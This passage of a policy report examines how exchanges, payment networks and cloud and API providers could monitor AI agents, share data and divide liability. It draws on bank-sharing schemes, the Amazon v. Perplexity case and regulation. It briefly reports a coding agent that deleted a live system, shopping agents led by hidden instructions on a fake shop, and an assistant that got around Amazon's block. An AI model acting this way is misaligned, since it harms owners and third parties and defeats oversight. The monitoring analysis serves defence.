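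These figures hold only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If both detectors flag heavy activity at night, harmless agents that are busy at night will set off both. If half of the network's 1,000 false alarms recurred at the cloud provider, there would be 500 false alerts to 81 true ones, and only 14% of the alerts would be correct. Two venues with different kinds of records, such as payments and computing use, therefore help each other more than two venues that measure the same thing.

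### Few confirmed cases and a moving baseline

A venue has to measure its detector's error rates on cases where somebody has established what happened. If a detector catches nine out of ten known cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. False-alarm rates are easier to measure because harmless agents are plentiful. Searching for anything unusual doesn't require known cases, but this method missed most of the criminal accounts in Project Hertha.

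The cases that people have collected are of limited use to a venue. Bollinger and colleagues point to the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It has documented hundreds of incidents from users' published conversations with AI systems. A payment network could not train a detector on these records, because they contain text rather than payments.

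Experts may also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud company was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Anyone labelling that case would have to decide whether the agent had misbehaved or its owner had given it too much access.

One remedy is to pool cases. In May, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced a trial that combines data from five banks to train better scam detectors. Venues that have just begun to monitor agents have even more reason to pool cases, because they have less experience with agents than banks have with scams.

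Many detectors also need a baseline, a description of normal behaviour to compare new activity with. Suppose 200,000 of the million agents run on one model, and its provider updates it. If 2% of them then behave differently enough to raise an alert, the network gets 4,000 extra false alarms, and its 90 true alerts are mixed in with 5,000 false ones. The network could learn a new baseline after each update, but if updates arrive every six weeks and learning takes three, the detector is useful only half the time. Any harmful behaviour the update introduced would also become part of the new baseline.

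Agents' tools also change. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. When agents help write tools for other agents, their abilities can change faster than a venue can learn what their normal behavior looks like.

Comparing an agent with others on the same model would remove many of these false alarms. If they all change on the same day, the update is the likely cause, but a change in only one agent probably means that something has happened to it. The comparison would miss a fault that all the agents share, as when the 2,000 savers' agents sold after a false report and each behaved just like its peers. A venue therefore also has to check whether the group as a whole is doing something harmful.

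### Activity split across accounts and venues

An operation spread over several accounts or venues, such as spoofing across two exchanges, may leave too little activity in each to stand out. Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet* reports that the Dutch government wanted banks to monitor payments together because, it argued, criminals often deposit money at several banks to avoid notice.

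An agent's activity can be split between companies even when no one is trying to hide it. A fraudulent agent might send its prompts to an API provider, run a fake shop on a cloud server and collect money through a payment network. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is harmful, and each company finds a pattern that is 20 times as common among harmful agents as among harmless ones. The evidence then combines as follows.

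| Evidence | Chance that the agent is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One company's | 0.2% |
| Two companies' | 3.8% |
| All three companies' | 44% |

No company would suspend a customer on a 0.2% chance, or even spend much time on the case, but a 44% chance justifies an investigation. As with the two detectors, the calculation assumes that the signals are unrelated. It also assumes that the companies know their records concern the same agent. Using three companies is not in itself evidence against an agent, because honest agents do so too.

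### A worked design for sharing events

To combine such evidence, venues need a common format for events, a common identifier for agents, a legal basis for sharing, and feedback on which alerts were right. Sharif's *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (2026) gives a detailed design for the format and the identifier.

Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, posted AEBA in April 2026 as an individual internet draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. No IETF working group produced it. Its intended status is "informational", so it would not be a standard even if published. The draft was due to expire on 17 October 2026 unless Sharif renewed it.

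Under this design, the software that runs the building firm's agent would write a signed record of each of the eleven payments to the supplier. Each record would contain the agent's identifier, the time, the type of action, and details such as the amount and recipient. It would also contain a sequence number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous record, so that nobody could remove a record unnoticed.

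A "collector" checks the signatures and discards duplicates. An "analyser" then compares the payments with the agent's behaviour over the past 24 hours and the past 90 days, and with that of similar agents. The 90-day comparison is meant to catch an attacker who shifts the 24-hour baseline by changing an agent's behaviour gradually. Eleven payments to one recipient within an hour should stand out against both periods. If somebody confirms that the agent is misbehaving, a registry revokes its identity and those of any agents it created. Other venues may rely on a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours in critical uses and seven days in others, so the agent could make many more payments before they learn of the revocation.

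AEBA requires a signed event whenever an agent's code or model version changes. A sudden change in behaviour without one raises suspicion. This should prevent many false alarms, but if an API provider changes a model without announcing it, the owner's software won't send an event, and the change could still raise suspicion. A thief with the agent's signing key could also send a signed event for an update that never happened.

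AEBA depends heavily on the owner's side, because the software that runs the agent also produces the records. A gap in the sequence numbers shows when a fault has lost some records, but there is no gap if the fault stops the software from writing them at all. An owner with something to hide can avoid AEBA entirely. Sharif also accepts that AEBA can't detect an agent that has been harmful from the start, because the harm is part of its baseline.

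Venues would also have trouble comparing their results. The analyser gives each event a score from 0 to 1, but every operator chooses how to weight the components, so a score of 0.7 at a cloud provider could mean something very different from 0.7 at a payment network. Combining the scores requires feedback on how often each one turned out to be right.

### How existing schemes have performed

Sharing data has been easiest for stock exchanges, because they keep similar records and answer to regulators who can demand those records. Since the 1980s, exchanges in many countries have shared trading data through the Intermarket Surveillance Group when a suspicious pattern spans more than one market. Members share this data confidentially, so outsiders can't easily judge how many cases the group has helped to solve.

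Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects registered American financial institutions from liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the scheme, counts more than 7,200 registered institutions in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Only about 1,690 of them mentioned 314(b) in a suspicious activity report that year, in a total of about 65,480 reports, or 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed. Banks may have shared information in other cases without mentioning 314(b), but the scheme evidently plays a small part in most banks' work.

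Uncertainty about the law may have discouraged banks from sharing information. FinCEN's June 2026 fact sheet confirms that sharing can cover suspected fraud, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) adds that banks can share personal data, including in real time. But they are not allowed to share suspicious activity reports or reveal that one exists, so a bank that passes on a warning may never learn whether the recipient reported the customer.

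Authorities also give banks little feedback on the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports that congressional auditors found the Justice Department had not provided arrest and conviction rates linked to the reports, as Congress had told it to do. Bankers interviewed by the auditors wanted more updates on current threats and tips for writing better reports (GAO, 2024).

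The best figures come from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a bank's report or a similar filing, while 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject. The reports seem to support investigations more often than they start them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the reporting system, contrasts the 11.7% figure with a FinCEN survey in which 86% of users said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. Both figures could be true, since a user who had opened just one investigation this way could answer yes, but neither measures how often reports are false alarms.

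Singapore's COSMIC platform is narrower and has clearer results. Six large banks have used it since April 2024 to share information about business customers who show several warning signs and exceed set thresholds. The platform covers misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons of mass destruction. A law passed for the purpose defines when banks may share information and how they must protect customers' confidentiality, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* explains.

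In its first year, COSMIC led to 461 additional suspicious transaction reports worth more than S$1.6 billion, the closure of 1,152 accounts and the discovery of two suspicious networks, according to the *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The figures show that sharing gave banks leads they would otherwise have lacked, but they don't include how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest businesses. Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's regulator plans to extend COSMIC to more banks and risks within two years, and says it must balance this against unjustified closures. FATF also found that most financial institutions in Singapore still report customers mainly after negative news coverage or a call from the authorities.

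Information sharing is less established among AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But in the best-documented incidents, companies improvised. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and it reported the Medicare breach to a public inbox.

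### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring

Dutch banks tried to pool far more data. In July 2020 they agreed to set up a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, to jointly search their customers' payments, and expected a change in the law to allow it (Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020)). The government's bill covered all customer transactions except payments under €100 by private individuals. According to Privacy-Web, the volume was 10 billion transactions a year by 35 million customers. The customer count is about twice the Dutch population, presumably because many people use more than one bank. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of these customers would raise 35,000 false alarms.

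The Dutch data protection authority called the plan a "banking dragnet" (quoted in IAPP, *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'*, 2022). The government revised the bill, but the authority still considered it unnecessary and disproportionate (NL Times, *Money laundering bill would still give Dutch banks too much surveillance power*, 2023). In 2024 the banks decided that their model was incompatible with a new EU regulation and began to wind the company down (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024).

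The EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets institutions pool data only about higher-risk customers and those whose risk they need more information to judge. In other ways it is broader than the Dutch bill. A government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, notes that institutions from different sectors and countries may take part and may share suspicious transactions. Supervisors must check the arrangements beforehand, and no institution may act against a customer on the shared information alone.

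These limits protect most customers from surveillance but weaken detection. Someone who spreads money across five banks may look low-risk at each, so no bank has a reason to share anything. The exception for customers whose risk is unclear may help, depending on how supervisors interpret it. Dutch ministers wrote in December 2025 that the central bank was working on EU guidance and that investigators and banks were testing what they could share in individual cases (Dutch Ministries of Finance and of Justice and Security's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025)).

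### A model for agents that cross venues

Monitoring agents that use an API provider, a cloud and a payment network requires a scheme that covers all three. Pooling all their data would detect the most, but prompts reveal even more than payments do, so the objections that stopped the Dutch plan would be stronger. COSMIC's approach, in which sharing starts only after one venue has found several warning signs, suits agents better.

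Venues could then search their own records instead of sending them to a central database. American investigators already use this method with banks under a companion provision, section 314(a). In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent banks 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per name. The banks did not have to hand over data about anyone else.

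Suppose a payment network suspects the fake shop that took 900 payments, nearly all from agents, in its first week. It sends the shop's web address, and any agent identifier it has, to the cloud provider and the API provider. The cloud provider replies that the same customer has set up 40 similar shops. The API provider finds that shopping agents that visited the site read hidden instructions to buy there. Neither has to disclose a full conversation or a customer list. An investigator reviews the evidence, and the payment network tells both companies the outcome, so each gains a confirmed case or learns that its alert was false.

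The main obstacle to sharing is legal. Section 314(b) protects only financial institutions, and COSMIC admits only banks. Singapore may come closest to a law that crosses sectors. Its police run a National Scams List, and banks that tried it found scam accounts nobody had reported. The government has proposed legislation to support similar sharing with cryptocurrency firms, telecoms companies and online services, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The scheme is for scams and might not cover an agent that overloads a website or misreads the news.

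A scheme triggered by suspicion also can't detect harm from correlated behaviour, because none of the 2,000 savers' agents would show any warning sign. Detecting it would require venues to share totals, such as how many agents on each model sold a share in the past minute. These totals need not identify any customer, so they raise fewer privacy problems. But they would reveal how much business each AI company has, which its competitors would like to know, so a regulator or another independent body should collect them. Bollinger and colleagues likewise call for infrastructure companies to share data with monitors independent of AI developers.

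## Who must watch, who pays and who may be shut out

No law requires venues to share totals of what each AI model's agents are doing. Existing duties cover each venue's own users, and lawmakers wrote most of them to address manipulation, fraud and money laundering. Exchanges have the heaviest duties and cloud providers the lightest. A venue that monitors its users can also exclude them, and Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have fought in court over that power.

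### Legal duties in late 2026

| Venue | Main duty to monitor | Would it cover honest owners' agents that do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU stock exchange | Prevent and detect insider dealing and manipulation | Only if their orders amount to manipulation |
| US stock exchange | Enforce securities law and its own rules on its members | Mainly if somebody broke a rule |
| US futures exchange | Prevent manipulation and disruption through real-time monitoring | Yes, if they disrupt the market |
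| Bank or payment firm | Detect fraud and suspected money laundering | Only if a payment looks unauthorised or criminal |
| Cloud provider | No general duty | No |
| Model API provider | No general duty, but the largest developers must manage and report severe risks | Only in extreme cases |

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges to maintain effective systems for finding abuse. The maximum fine for a company that fails to do so must be at least €2.5 million or 2% of its annual turnover. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a stock exchange to be able to enforce the law on its members and to actually enforce it.

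The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures exchanges, and its "core principles" suit AI agents better. An exchange must monitor trading as it happens, and its surveillance software must process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the close. It must also have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. This duty could cover 2,000 agents that all misread the same report, because a disruption doesn't have to be intentional.

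Payment firms in the EU must monitor transactions for signs of fraud. American banks must report suspected money laundering. American card networks must have an anti-money-laundering programme but are not required to file these reports.

The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general duty for cloud providers to monitor what customers store or send. A hosting company can become liable if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up, and it must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The United States has no general monitoring duty either, and its draft rule on verifying foreign customers has not been finalized. A cloud provider therefore has no legal duty to look for a travel company's agent that overloads a hotel's website, though the hotel can complain.

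The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent selling shares on false news would not count as one. Neither law would usually cover a company that only hosts another developer's open-weight model.

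California's lawsuit against OpenAI could extend these duties. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over incidents that included the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Blycha and colleagues, it accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. The case mainly concerns OpenAI's supervision of its own agents. Even if California wins, a court might not expect the same care from a company whose customers run the agents.

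### Why venues may monitor too little

Exchanges, brokers and card networks earn more when their customers trade or buy more, and cloud and API providers charge for usage. Monitoring costs money and sometimes drives away customers, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a cloud provider that stops an agent from attacking a hotel's website protects the hotel but loses a customer.

Suppose a broker hosts agents for 100,000 customers. Better monitoring would cost $5 million a year and prevent $12 million of harm. Of that harm, $1 million would otherwise fall on the broker, $3 million on its customers and $8 million on everyone else. Monitoring is worthwhile overall, but whether the broker saves money depends on who can claim compensation from it.

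| Whom the broker must compensate | Harm the broker would pay for | Is it worth spending $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1 million | No |
| Its customers | $4 million | No |
| Everyone, if victims can trace all the harm to it | $12 million | Yes |
| Everyone, if outsiders can trace only a tenth | $4.8 million | No |

Victims can hold a venue liable only if they can find out that it hosted the agent, so liability would give venues a reason to keep poor records. American courts also generally protect exchanges from private lawsuits over how they regulate their members.

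A second problem is that liability can lead a venue to ban agents. If the broker earns $3 million a year from agentic accounts and monitoring them costs $5 million, banning them is cheaper. Its customers might value their agents at far more than $3 million, but the broker has no reason to consider that value.

Another option is strict liability, under which owners pay even if they took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues call this an open legal question. They argue that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless the firms had a way to manage and insure the risk. It could also discourage private customers, few of whom could pay for a market disruption.

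British payment rules impose a more limited form of liability. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The bank that received the money normally pays half, even though the victim is not its customer, which gives it a reason to look for scammers among its account holders. A similar rule for AI agents would divide the cost of a mistaken purchase among the companies that could have stopped it, but it would not work for a fall in share prices that caused small losses for thousands of investors.

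Under a legal duty to monitor, no one has to trace harm afterwards, but regulators can more easily check that a venue has surveillance software than that it acts on the results. In 2013 the Chicago Board Options Exchange paid a $6 million penalty after the SEC found that it had failed to enforce short-selling rules against a member firm and had helped the firm respond to the SEC's investigation.

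Fees could pay for monitoring but would deter little harm. EU law lets exchanges charge more for orders that traders later cancel, which discourages heavy message traffic. The savers' 2,000 agents send one order each, so a charge of one cent per order would cost them $20 in total. The $5 million would come to $50 a year for each of the broker's 100,000 agents. Robinhood's agentic accounts held roughly $1,700 on average in autumn 2026, so a $50 fee would take about 3% of the average balance.

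For exchanges and brokers, the best option is probably a duty to monitor agents and share the cost. Much of American stock surveillance already works this way, through FINRA. A cloud provider knows less about what its customers are supposed to be doing, so a duty to respond quickly to credible complaints would suit it better. The hotel would report the flood of traffic, and the provider would have to slow it within, say, an hour. This would not help victims who don't know they have been harmed, such as Services Australia before OpenAI's email.

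### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A stock exchange that excludes a broker must follow a fair procedure, and the broker can appeal to the SEC. The exchange's rules also must not discriminate unfairly between customers. An online shop has no comparable duties.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet was not welcome there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier, which Perplexity got around within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted by PPC Land. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on somebody's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

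On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop the purchases while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access". Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The Electronic Frontier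 Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others told the court in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The judges concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

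The ruling is narrow. It doesn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that this could expose users to legal claims. He also sees a difficult trade-off, because websites need legal power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more of it than they need.

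On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, and relies on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Evidence that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly could undermine the August ruling. Direct contact between servers also matters for agents that run entirely in their maker's cloud, since the user's computer may never connect to the shop, but the ruling does not decide such cases.

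Amazon had begun blocking another assistant, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service. The block shows that a shop can exclude an agent without winning in court if it can recognise the agent.

### Security, choice and disclosure

Amazon gives security as one reason for excluding these agents. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It added that Comet's efforts to avoid identification made these risks harder to manage. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Meta likewise says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

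These objections are strong reasons for agents to identify themselves. If an unidentified agent logs in from a new address and buys three laptops, a shop may not be able to tell it from a thief with a stolen password. There is less reason to exclude an agent that does identify itself, because the shop could set limits for it or ask the customer to confirm large orders.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and Perplexity accuses it of wanting to show customers advertisements. In its public statement on Comet, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. According to Payments Dive, Perplexity instead compares its agent to an assistant or employee whom the customer has a right to hire. A restaurant would seldom ask whether a customer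 had sent an assistant to collect an order, though it can refuse to work with a delivery company.

Pattison and colleagues largely side with the customer, proposing that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Platforms would disclose their rules, and in return agents would identify themselves. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would only have to prove that somebody had authorised it.

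A restriction would also have to pass a three-part test. It must help to achieve its stated aim, no milder measure could achieve that aim, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. The hotel chain's limit of 50 requests a second would probably pass. A ban on all outside assistants, meant to prevent fraud, would probably fail if the shop could check signatures and cap spending instead. Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud and third parties' privacy as legitimate grounds for a restriction, but not protecting a platform's competitive position. They doubt that lost advertising income should count either, since people may already block advertisements.

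Platforms can reply that agents are expensive to serve. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. In 2000 a court stopped a price-comparison service whose program accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But most AI traffic comes from programs that collect training data. By one estimate, based on websites that use Cloudflare, these programs at their 2025 peak produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. A platform that could tell the two apart could block the data-collection programs and still admit users' agents.

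Platforms own their systems, and American competition law generally does not require a company to help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues concede this and want new legislation. They also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could act against platforms that secretly block or slow agents, on the grounds that this misleads customers.

Disclosing detailed rules weakens security because it helps attackers stay just below the limits. A platform could avoid most of this risk by publishing what it forbids and how to appeal, while keeping its fraud thresholds secret. Customers would then know whether their agents were allowed on the platform before paying for a subscription.

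The power to exclude agents also affects people who investigate platforms. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a brief that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The brief supported a narrower reading of those laws, but neither stricter surveillance nor a right to shop. A researcher checking whether a shop charges some customers more than others might need the same kinds of tools the shop wants to ban.

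### What complete records would reveal

Suppose a woman uses one agent for most of her errands. In a month, it asks her bank about an overdraft, contacts a family lawyer, searches for one-bedroom flats and buys a second phone. Each company's record is ordinary on its own, but anyone who combined the records under the agent's identifier might conclude that she was planning to leave her partner. She may also have said so in her prompts.

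European courts have objected to wholesale recording even when it excluded the contents of messages. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law requiring telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's communications for between six months and two years. One objection was that the law covered people with no link to serious crime. A rule requiring every venue to keep a complete record of every agent's actions would face a similar challenge.

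Data minimisation, a principle of EU privacy law, means collecting only what a task requires. A cloud provider can spot the attack on the hotel by counting the requests to each address, without reading their contents. Totals without names would be enough to reveal the savers' rush to sell.

Deleting records quickly makes some harm impossible to investigate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months after it happened by reviewing old runs, so a 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence. Those records came from OpenAI's own training and testing, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations do. A venue could therefore keep basic records of agents' actions for a year but delete conversations after a few weeks, unless an alert gave it a reason to keep particular ones.

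Court oversight could limit who sees the rest. For example, the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose could be required to get a judge's order before revealing an agent's owner, except in an emergency. Without such rules, American constitutional protection is patchy. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers generally have no constitutional privacy right in their bank's records, but in 2018 it required a warrant for extended records of a phone's location. It is unclear how these decisions apply to a record of everything an agent has done.

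Courts can also make companies keep more data. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September, and the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Minimisation protects users better than court oversight here, because a company can't be made to hand over records it never created.

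### What regulators have proposed and discussed

| Status in late 2026 | Measure | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Exchanges' and payment firms' monitoring duties | Regulators can penalise firms that fail to comply |
| Law | Incident reporting by the largest AI developers in the EU and California | Covers severe incidents, not ordinary agent errors |
| Proposed | The AI AGENT Act, a draft American bill on access for agents | None until Congress passes it |
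| Under consultation | The Financial Stability Board's work on AI in finance | Could influence national rules |
| Discussed | Identifying the customers behind trading agents | No new duty |
| Discussed | Sarah Breeden's market-wide guardrails for faulty AI models | No trigger or design |

Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Pattison and colleagues consider it very close to their own proposals.

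The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, opened its consultation in June. The Board's recommendations are not legally binding, so national authorities would have to write and enforce any new duties for venues.

In September, the CFTC announced a series of public forums on financial technology and devoted the first, on 28 October, to AI and "agentic finance". Its chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a household appliance that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*. He asked whether the developer of such an agent would have to register, who would be responsible for its actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades.

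Selig said current rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. He also warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike and that their speed could make surveillance harder. But he also saw benefits, such as giving small traders risk-management tools that only institutions have now. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he asked the industry for advice. Neither account mentions a proposed rule.

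In August, at the first meeting of a CFTC advisory committee, industry participants had already advised the agency to regulate conduct rather than particular models or tools, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*. One recommended ensuring that a responsible person or company remains identifiable however an order originates. The same participant cited as a warning an earlier CFTC proposal on automated trading that was controversial because it would have given the agency access to firms' source code. The CFTC withdrew it in 2020.

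Regulating conduct works well for spoofing, where somebody has placed misleading orders, but poorly for the savers' agents, because each owner is identifiable and none has done anything wrong. To find the cause, an exchange would need information about technology, specifically which model each agent used. The CFTC could ask for that information without demanding source code. Since futures exchanges already have to prevent disruptions, the agency could start by asking them how they would recognise one caused by a shared model.
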